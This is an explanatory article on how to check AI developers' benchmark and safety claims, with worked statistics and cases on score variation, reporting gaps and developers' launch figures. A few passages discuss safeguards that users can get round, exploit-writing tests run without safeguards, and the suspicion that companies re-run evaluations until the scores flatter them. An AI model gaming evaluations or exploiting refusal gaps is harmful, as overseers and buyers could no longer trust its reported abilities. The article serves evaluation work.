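# Checking AI developers' capability claims when independent tests and acceptance tests disagree

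## Who makes claims about AI systems, and who tests them

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and they publish much of what they find, such as its score on a science exam, the share of software bugs it fixed, or a finding that it refused to help with a weapon. Each of these is a claim, meaning a statement by a developer or supplier about what a named AI system can do, or will not do, under stated conditions.

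Other people test the same systems, and their results often differ. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzle games when run with one kind of supporting software and 99.9% with another. People who buy, regulate or rely on such systems need a way to interpret such different scores.

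### Developer, customer, evaluator

Older industries have terms for who tests a product. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the first party (the supplier or manufacturer), the second party (the purchaser or user) and the third party (an independent body with no interest in transactions between the other two). For AI systems, these are the developer, the customer and the third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a system but is neither its developer nor its customer.

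A developer wants to know whether its new model beats the last one and is safe to release, but it also wants to sell the model. A high score on a test of skill helps it attract customers and investors. On a test of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, it prefers a low score, which removes a reason to delay the release. These preferences can affect a result even if nobody cheats. Wallace (1986), in *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing*, warned US federal agencies that a developer testing in the customer's environment may write tests that show only the features it already knows to work. She advised that the customer write the stressful and unusual test cases.

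Customers ask the narrower question of whether a system will do their work at a cost they can afford. Before signing a contract, they benefit from an accurate answer, whether it is good or bad. After signing, they may have other interests in the result. A failed test can help them negotiate a lower price or get out of a purchase they regret, while a pass vindicates whoever chose the supplier.

Evaluators want figures that other people trust and can compare, but they vary in how independent they are. ANSI, the American national standards body, counts a testing laboratory as independent only if it has no interest in the organisation that supplies the product and no interest in the product as a user. Few AI evaluators could meet a strict reading of that definition. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges that the foundation takes donations and computing credits from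 AI companies. The foundation discloses them, gives sponsors no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and excludes staff with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's models.

Evaluators are tied to developers by more than money. The foundation keeps many of its tasks private to guard against contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. But to test a commercial model, it must send those tasks to outside servers, often the developer's own. It requires the companies to retain none of the data, but concedes that some may leak over time. It also has a small budget, with a cap of $10,000 per run and one run per result, while a large developer can spend far more on its own tests. Some evaluators are embedded, meaning they work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. They see more than outside evaluators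 do, but also depend more on the developer.

Evaluators can also have an interest in the score. An evaluator that publishes its own test benefits if the test stays hard enough to tell models apart, and a surprisingly high or low result attracts readers. These incentives are probably weaker than the developer's, but they are still a reason to check whether a third-party evaluator is disinterested.

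### How a benchmark score comes about

Most published scores for AI systems come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

Suppose a company called Larch sells a model, Larch-2, and a benchmark consists of 100 bookkeeping tasks. Each task is a folder of invoices with a question, such as how much sales tax the business owes for the quarter. The benchmark's makers have an answer key. A tester follows these steps to get a score.

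1. She picks a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model. Developers make many, before and after release; she takes the one dated 3 March.
2. She sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model spends before it answers. She chooses "high".
3. She places the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Hers lets the model open files and use a calculator, tells it how to write its answer, and stops it after thirty minutes.
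4. The model attempts all 100 tasks, and a scoring program compares each final figure with the key. It finds 72 matches, so the score is 72%.

A second tester runs the same 100 tasks at medium effort, with no calculator in the harness, and gets 61%. Both counts are correct. The 72% reported for Larch-2 applies to a particular checkpoint, effort, harness and scoring rule, and the second tester used a different effort and harness. The scoring rule alone can also lower a score. If the scoring program recognises "1,240.00" but not "$1,240", the model loses marks for right answers.

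Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing only the harness can shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The score moved by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The right harness depends on what the tester wants to learn. Epoch AI recommends a single standard harness for comparing models. To find out how far the best systems have come, it recommends the leading commercial products, although this makes results somewhat less reproducible. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can through settings, tools, prompts or extra training. Two honest testers can put very different amounts of effort into elicitation, even with the same model.

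### What an acceptance test is

A buyer who is about to pay for a system needs an acceptance test rather than a benchmark. The buyer and seller agree on this test in advance, and its result decides whether the buyer must take and pay for the system. The test measures the system against a specification, which is a written list of checkable requirements.

The practice is older than software, and one of the clearest early cases is the US Army Signal Corps' advertisement for a flying machine in December 1907. Under its terms, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486* (2002), the Army would accept a machine only after a trial flight that met every requirement, and the manufacturer would pay for the tests. The machine had to carry two people with a combined weight of about 350 pounds, stay in the air for an hour, and land at its starting point fit to take off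 again at once. The target speed was 40 miles per hour, and the Army tied the price to it. According to the magazine, a machine that managed 36 miles per hour would earn 60% of the price and one that reached 44 would earn 140%, while the Army would reject anything slower than 36. The specification defined speed as the average over a course of more than five miles, flown both with and against the wind.

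Orville and Wilbur Wright took the contract at $25,000. *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) recounts the trials. The brothers had met part of the requirements in September 1908 when a propeller cracked in flight and the crash killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. They returned the next summer with a rebuilt machine. On 27 July 1909 Orville flew with a passenger for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds, and three days later he flew the speed course. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives his average speed as 42.583 miles per hour and the final price as $30,000. That was 120% of the contract price, the rate for 42 miles per hour.

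Neither the Army nor the Wrights were neutral. The Signal Corps, Bradsher notes, was very eager for the brothers to succeed because its chief believed the country was falling behind Germany and France. The Army also let the Wrights choose the passenger for the speed flight. They chose Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois, who later wrote that they picked him for his short stature, light weight and skill with maps. The rules allowed all of this. The result was protected because the Army had put the figures in writing a year and a half earlier and its officers timed the flight.

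Buyers began running acceptance tests on computers almost as soon as anyone sold them. In March 1951 the US Census Bureau tested UNIVAC, its first electronic computer, using tests it had written with the National Bureau of Standards. *The UNIVAC system* (Eckert, Weiner and colleagues, 1951), written by the machine's makers, describes one test in which the computer recorded about 1.4 million digits on tape, read them back and compared them with the originals, then made 700 passes over a single spot of tape to check for wear. The testers repeated this 19 times. The device that copied punched cards to tape had to produce ten good reels in 12 hours. It produced more than 15 reels in ten hours. The testers checked 14 and found 11 satisfactory, and the Bureau accepted the device for payment.

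The first copying device met the Bureau's requirement of ten good reels in 12 hours, so its three bad reels out of 14 did not matter, though they would look poor in a ranking of tape machines. By the time Eckert and colleagues had a second device tested, six months into its use, the Bureau had changed its requirement. It dropped the digit-by-digit check because it was now satisfied with how the devices read cards. The test now began with eight hours of ordinary work during which no engineer was allowed to touch the machine.

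Software contracts adopted the idea and its financial consequences. Wallace and Cherniavsky (1990), in *Guide to Software Acceptance*, explain that acceptance under a contract means payment or the developer's release from further work, and that the test at delivery is usually the buyer's last chance to seek redress. Likewise, in current US government purchasing, acceptance is an acknowledgement that the goods or services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Subpart 46.5*). *Subpart 46.1* also allows conditional acceptance, in which the government takes goods that fall short of the requirements and the contractor must correct them by a set date.

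The developer, the customer or a third party may run the test. Wallace lists arrangements ranging from one where the developer plans the tests and the customer watches to one where a hired third party plans and runs everything. In each case, the customer makes the decision.

An acceptance test determines whether one system meets one buyer's requirement, whereas a benchmark ranks systems on common tasks and nobody has to act on the ranking. Suppose an accounting firm wants to use Larch-2 on its own invoices, many of them handwritten, and needs no more than one wrong total in 50 at under 20 cents per invoice. The firm can learn very little about whether Larch-2 meets that requirement from its 72% on the bookkeeping benchmark. A rival that scored 80% might cost too much, and a model far down the ranking might pass. Wallace observes that when a buyer tries several similar products in order to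 choose one, the test becomes more like a benchmark, because every product has to face the same repeatable cases.

### Can, does reliably, cannot or will not

Claims about AI systems also differ in how much evidence they need, and much apparent disagreement arises because people treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

One genuine success is enough to show that a system *can* do something. The flight of 27 July 1909 proved that the Wrights' machine could carry two people for over an hour, and no number of failed flights would have disproved that.

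It did not prove that the machine would do so every day, as the previous year's crash had shown. A claim that a system does something *reliably* is a claim about how often it succeeds, and testing it takes many trials under the conditions of use. If Larch-2 gets 95% of invoices right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through a batch of 40 without a mistake is only about 13% (0.95^40). Repeating the same tasks matters as well as testing many of them. The UNIVAC testers ran the same tape test repeatedly, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation scores a model on a single run, which gives the share of tasks it solved that time but does not show whether it would solve the same ones again.

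Claims that a system *cannot* or *will not* do something are the hardest to support, because they cover every attempt that anyone might make. A tester who fails to get a dangerous result from a model may have found a real limit, or may have used a poor harness or given up early, so support for a "cannot" claim depends on how well the tester tried to elicit the ability. A "will not" claim usually rests on safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that limit what users can get from the model. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a user who gets round the refusal has full use of that ability. Rare failures make both claims harder to test. If a safeguard fails once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure.

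### The order of work

When a developer's result and someone else's disagree, checking possible explanations in the right order saves a lot of effort. The first step is to state the claim exactly, because the two results may not conflict. They may concern different checkpoints, or one may be about what the system can do and the other about how often it does it. The second step is to consider chance. If the testers of Larch-2 had got 72% and 68% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the gap could easily be due to which tasks each set happened to include. If chance is an unlikely explanation, the next step is to check how the tests were run, which model each tester had, and the test itself.

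Weighing the sources' trustworthiness comes only after the search for technical causes of the disagreement. A trustworthy evaluator with a broken test harness will still get wrong results, and a developer with a stake in the outcome may have measured its model correctly. Incentives matter most when the technical search is finished and a gap remains unexplained.

The last step is to decide, which depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as on which figure seems nearer the truth. A buyer can reasonably turn down a system that she thinks is probably good enough if a bad purchase would harm her far more than another month's delay.

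## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and a model saturates a benchmark when it solves almost all of its problems. A tester who wanted to check the claim would not know which version of Astra to use, how long to let it think or how many tries to allow. If she got 90%, OpenAI could answer that she had used the wrong settings, and she could not show otherwise.

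A claim is testable when another tester can repeat the measurement and both sides know beforehand which results would count against it. For a benchmark score, this requires ten pieces of information.

### The ten fields

The first two fields record the checkpoint and whether it is the product on sale or an internal version. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test without the safeguards that customers get, and the version on sale at launch refused to write such attacks. The score helps show how dangerous the underlying model is, but a security firm could not buy a version that performed this way at launch.

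The next details to state are the reasoning effort and the harness, including any added instructions. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unnecessary files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote and said it had not tuned the message for the test. A tester who left the message out might get a lower score.

The fifth field is the task set and its version. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, find that GPT-5's claimed score of 99.4% on "MATH" is for MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. A score can also depend on the benchmark's version. OpenAI's page gives Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but the firm itself has listed the model at 57, probably because it had revised the index.

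The number of attempts per task can change a score substantially. When Epoch AI ran an older model, GPT-5 Pro, twice on an earlier 48-problem edition of Tier 4, it solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports this as 13% for one attempt and 17% for two. The 17% is evidence of what the model can do, but a user who asks once will get a result closer to the 13%.

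The seventh field is the scoring rule. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, OpenAI deducts points for long replies because length alone can earn marks. Astra's score is 68.2 before the deduction and 64.7 after.

The last three fields are the resource limit, the date and the margin of error. The resource limit may be in money, minutes or the number of steps the model may take. The date matters because developers update models and benchmark makers correct tasks. The margin of error is usually a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score.

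With all ten fields filled in, the claim "Larch-2 scores 72% at bookkeeping" would read: "On 10 March, the 3 March checkpoint of Larch-2, as sold to customers, ran at high effort in a harness with file access and a calculator. It made one attempt at each of the 100 tasks in version 1 of the benchmark, with a limit of thirty minutes per task. Its final figure matched the answer key on 72 tasks, with a standard error of 4.5 points." This is too long for an advertisement, but it has enough detail for a rival, customer or regulator to repeat the test.

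### A launch claim, field by field

OpenAI's 98% is rounded from the 97.6% in the table further down its page. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private ones. Forty out of 41 is 97.6%, while 42 out of 43 is 97.7%, so the score almost certainly means that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems. The other fields are harder to recover.

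| Field | What OpenAI states | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | "GPT-6 Astra" | Which saved version |
| On sale or internal | Its research environment or its public programming interface (API) | Which of the two produced this score |
| Reasoning effort | The "maximum at any effort" | Which level that was |
| Harness | Nothing for this score | Tools, memory and instructions |
| Task set and version | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | The number of problems |
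| Attempts per task | Nothing | Whether Astra had one try or several |
| Scoring rule | A percentage | How a grader decides that an answer is right |
| Spending limit | Nothing | Time, computation or money per problem |
| Date | The launch date | When the test took place |
| Margin of error | Nothing | Any estimate of chance error |

In full, the claim is that some version of Astra, at whichever effort level scored highest, solved 40 of 41 problems, with the tools, budget and number of attempts unstated. This is still evidence of great mathematical ability, but a buyer could not use it to predict what a mathematics department would get for its subscription.

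### Figures that changed within hours

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of this page for the magazine Fortune. She found that several figures had changed after OpenAI first published them and that some had changed back, so the date matters more than usual here. The table combines her findings with the page as it stood on 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 is a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

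| Figure | First copy, 3 September | Later on 3 September | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |

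OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available models could do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told her that late changes were not unusual because settings are still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

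Noise could reasonably explain part of the variation in scores. With 41 problems, each is worth 2.4 percentage points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's dip to 80.5% was a difference of one problem. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more, solving 36 problems, then 32, 34 and 36, but different runs or settings could also have produced that.

The changes in the hallucination figures are harder to attribute to noise. Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values. A fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers, so OpenAI probably replaced the original results and later restored them. Its general statement about noise does not explain why it preferred either set.

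The ExploitBench row is for an internal version of the test, with 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. OpenAI has given two explanations for the difference between the 5.5% and 11.5% scores. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. By 5 September it had restored the 5.5%, but it added a footnote calling that figure an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers would not face. A customer should expect 5.5% if the first explanation is right, and something nearer 11.5% if the second is. Astra's 39% is about seven times the lower figure and about 3.4 times the higher one.

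A missing field in the same row makes the score hard to interpret. With one all-or-nothing attempt at each of the 20 flaws, every score would be a multiple of 5%. A score of 5.5% means that OpenAI either averaged several attempts or gave partial credit, and the footnote does not state which.

Not all of the changes favoured Astra. OpenAI doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score, which narrowed Astra's lead, and raised two Anthropic models' scores on HealthBench Professional. The pattern is as consistent with hurried corrections as with a search for flattering numbers.

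Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions to raise its scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", and that this helps its marketing. They also criticised OpenAI's system card, which describes its safety tests, for giving almost no detail about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. The complaint about missing detail is easier to confirm than the suspicion that OpenAI re-ran tests until it liked the results, which nobody has shown.

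The launch page does not define what the 4.2% is a percentage of. OpenAI lists it under "Alignment", and the accompanying text describes a test of misleading claims that Astra makes about its own capabilities, on which it did about three times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also about three, so the figure probably comes from this test. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead covers factual errors in conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. Artificial Analysis has a third test, on which Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 4.2% and 51% figures come from different tests that share a name, so a reader who compares them might wrongly conclude that somebody is lying.

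OpenAI handled a later correction better. On 22 September it revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card and added the date and the reason, a misconfigured evaluation, to a change log at the top. The log did not list the old values, but readers can tell that any of these scores copied before that date are out of date. The launch page had no change log. On 5 September its English edition listed a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4 for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Five days later the Japanese edition listed 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

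### What "maximum at any effort" means for a buyer

OpenAI notes under its tables that scores "are the maximum at any effort". Astra has five effort levels, and OpenAI reports the highest score across them for each benchmark. Different rows may therefore come from different levels, and a customer may not be able to get all the published scores at any single setting.

The setting that gets the best score can also be slow and expensive. On its own index, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 57 on max, 55 on both xhigh and high, 52 on medium and 43 on low. An average task took 19.2 minutes at max, 8.0 at high and 3.1 at low. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts the cost at max at $6.24 per task. A buyer who chose high over max would lose two points and save more than half the time. One who chose low for quick replies would be using a system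 that scored 14 points below the headline figure.

The maximum is a fair measure of how far the model can go, which matters for judging dangerous abilities. A buyer should ask for the score at the level she intends to pay for, along with the time and cost per task.

### The best of several runs

Picking the highest of several results also raises a score by luck. Suppose Larch runs Larch-2 many times on the same 100 bookkeeping tasks with the same settings, and the model averages 72%. Single runs land a few points above or below that because the model's answers vary. If Larch publishes only its best run, the score will usually be too high.

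Reporting the better of two equally good runs inflates a score by about 0.56 standard errors on average, if the chance errors are independent and normally distributed. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is right in the long run, so the inflation is half the expected distance. The difference between the two scores has a standard error √2 times that of one score, and the average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error. The expected distance is therefore √2 × 0.80, or about 1.13, standard errors of a single score, and half of that is about 0.56.

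For larger numbers of runs, the same reasoning needs numerical calculation, which gives 1.16 standard errors for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. If Larch-2's score has a standard error of 3 points from run to run, Larch could expect to publish 73.7% after two runs, 75.5% after five and 76.6% after ten, with no change to the model. This gain comes only from variation between runs. If the benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, they raise the score of every run equally, and running it again doesn't add to that effect.

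Choosing the highest score among Astra's five effort levels also inflates the result. If OpenAI ran each level once and all five were equally good, this choice would add 1.16 standard errors on average. The real inflation is smaller because the levels are not equally good, and a level that is much better than the rest would score highest without luck. Choosing from several runs at each level would add more, and OpenAI does not state how many runs it made.

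The inflation is most misleading in comparisons. Forlini reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards. If a rival's score comes from one run and the developer's own is the best of ten, part of the gap is luck. A developer can easily correct this by using early runs to choose its settings, then running the test again and publishing the new result whatever it is. It can also publish the average of all its runs and the number of runs.

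### What reporting standards ask for

Several groups have tried to turn lists like the ten fields into a standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for developers' reports on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers using it are expected to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of test items, the scoring method, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Under STREAM, the item count that Reuel and Hardy did not find in Astra's system card would be a basic requirement, but the first version covers only chemical and biological tests.

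STREAM also covers how a developer draws conclusions from a score. The developer should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote that down before the test. It should also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues let a developer give those to an independent body, which contributes a statement to the report. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every item and still have run a poor test.

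Developers already share many details privately with national AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing more would let a wider group of experts find flaws, which is particularly useful because some pre-release testing is done under severe time pressure. Governments have begun to give evaluators similar advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to state an evaluation's purpose and the uses it should inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and procedures. It is part of a series with contributions from the European Union, France and Singapore.

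The 2026 evaluation cards project, of which Reuel is a lead author, collects published results automatically and shows readers which fields are missing, instead of asking developers to fill in another form. The minimum information it lists for repeating a test is the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the model's output. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, it adds the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

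Few results meet that minimum. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Every result from the multi-step tests lacked the plan and the limits. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained on average none of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' entries.

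These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. The project draws on databases and leaderboards, so it may have missed settings that developers disclosed in footnotes. But a buyer who compares models on a leaderboard sees much the same record, and she will rarely find scores from a second party there, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. In 52% of 181 groups of results where several organisations had measured the same thing, the results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those differences may be noise.

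## Deciding whether two scores differ by more than chance

Whether a five-point gap is likely to be noise depends mostly on how many questions are on the test. The gap is a single answer on a 20-question test but 500 answers on a 10,000-question test, where chance would almost never produce it.

### The standard error of a score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the many similar questions that its makers could have written, and another sample would have been slightly easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this idea. For questions that a grader marks right or wrong, the standard error is

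SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 85% on 198 questions, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the whole range of possible questions, so a reported 85% is compatible with anything from 80% to 90%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

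The formula works badly for small tests and for scores close to 100%. Astra's 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4 would give a range of 92.8% to 102.3%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives about 87% to 99.6%. Experts disagree about how many questions the simple formula needs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts it above about 100, while Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in a position paper cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), advise against it below a few hundred.

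If two testers used different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two scores near 85%, each on its own set of 198 questions, that is 3.6 points, so a gap of less than 7 points could easily be chance.

### Variation between runs

Models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, on the 198 questions of a science benchmark called GPQA Diamond. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and randomness settings. The scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the same implementation, so a tester who saw only the 74% and the 80% might have wasted time looking for a cause that did not exist.

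Averaging several runs reduces this run-to-run error, but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Compared with a single run, averaging two runs cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against reducing the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and may shift its average score.

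When two testers give the same model the same questions, their scores can differ only because of run-to-run error or differences in method. A buyer who wants to know how the model will do on other questions has to allow for both run-to-run error and error from the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore advises readers to treat error bars based only on reruns as a lower bound.

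### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose Larch-2's 100 bookkeeping tasks came from 20 businesses, five from each. A model that can't read one business's invoices will probably fail all five of its tasks. In the extreme case, if each business's tasks always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would have only 20 independent tasks, and the standard error of Larch-2's 72% would be 10 points instead of 4.5.

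Real benchmarks usually fall between these extremes. Miller's correction treats each group as a cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. The added term is positive when a model tends to get questions in the same cluster right or wrong together. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each given in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it tripled the standard error.

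Sixteen runs of the same 198 questions produce 3,168 answers, but a tester who uses n = 3,168 in the simple formula will get an error estimate far too small for judging the model's general skill.

### Comparing question by question

When two testers have used the same questions, it is best to compare their results question by question. The two tests of Larch-2 in the first section used different set-ups and gave 72% and 61%. If the testers had used different questions, the 11-point gap would have a standard error of 6.6 points and could be due to chance.

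They used the same 100 tasks, though, and suppose they kept records:

| | Second tester: right | Second tester: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tester: right | 58 | 14 |
| First tester: wrong | 3 | 25 |

The two testers got the same result on 83 tasks, so those tasks give no evidence about which set-up was better. The first set-up won 14 of the other 17. If the set-ups were equally good, each of the 17 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The equivalent standard error of the gap is 4.0 points instead of 6.6.

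In Wang's example, two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, need to differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison detects the difference. Pairing the two models' results on each question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Few developers publish the question-level records that pairing requires. For readers without them, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models are each run once on the same test, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about the same as that of one score. For scores near 85% on 198 questions, that is 2.5 points, rather than the 3.6 points obtained by treating the scores as independent.

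### Epoch AI's check of eight developers

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond to check whether developers exaggerate. The benchmark has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access.

For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested and looked up the score in the developer's launch material. It treated its own score as the true value and tested whether the developer's score differed from it by more than chance would explain, using the conventional 5% probability threshold. The last column of this table is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

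| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 | −2.4 to +4.8 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 | −3.6 to +7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 | −5.5 to +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 | −1.8 to +7.4 |
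| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | −2.8 to +3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 | −2.7 to +5.9 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 | −4.0 to +4.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 | −7.1 to +1.7 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if chance were the only cause. All eight p-values are far above 0.05, so Epoch AI found no significant gap and concluded that systematic exaggeration seems to be rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, where the model is asked many times and its most common answer is submitted.

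This is reassuring about large exaggerations, but the test could not reliably detect small ones. It flags a gap only if it exceeds 1.96 of Epoch AI's standard errors, about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 points for Opus 4.1. Under the test's assumptions, if a developer had inflated its score by 4 points, a test with a typical standard error of 2.7 points would have detected it only about a third of the time.

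The error estimates are also questionable. Epoch AI ignored the chance error in the developer's score, which by itself makes the test flag gaps too often. But its standard errors appear to follow Miller's method, which includes variation from the choice of questions. The developers and Epoch AI used the same benchmark, so including that variation makes the test flag gaps too rarely. The second problem is probably larger where Epoch AI averaged many runs. If the errors were the right size, about a third of the eight gaps should be larger than one standard error, and the chance that none would be is about 5%. None of them is.

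One of the eight scores came from a third party rather than the developer. Epoch AI used it because Mistral had not published a GPQA result but had endorsed this figure. It was the only score well below Epoch AI's own.

The comparison also includes only one model per developer, so it leaves out a case that Epoch AI describes elsewhere. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors.

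The comparison also doesn't cover other benchmarks or any model released after 2025. Repeating it with the newest models would reveal little, because they score close to the top of the scale. If a model's true score is 95%, its developer can overstate it by at most five points. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% at its xhigh effort setting and 96.1% at max, a difference of less than half a question. Vals AI, another firm that tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new models, and the top four models on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard are within about one point of each other.

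### What the gaps show together

An exaggeration too small to detect in any one model might be detectable in the average. The seven self-reported gaps average +1.1 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that average is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by seven, or about 1.0. The 95% range is therefore −0.9 to +3.1 points.

This makes it unlikely that these seven scores are too high by much more than 3 points on average, but some exaggeration is still possible. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be positive only about 6% of the time. This weakly suggests a small tilt in the developers' favour but doesn't establish one.

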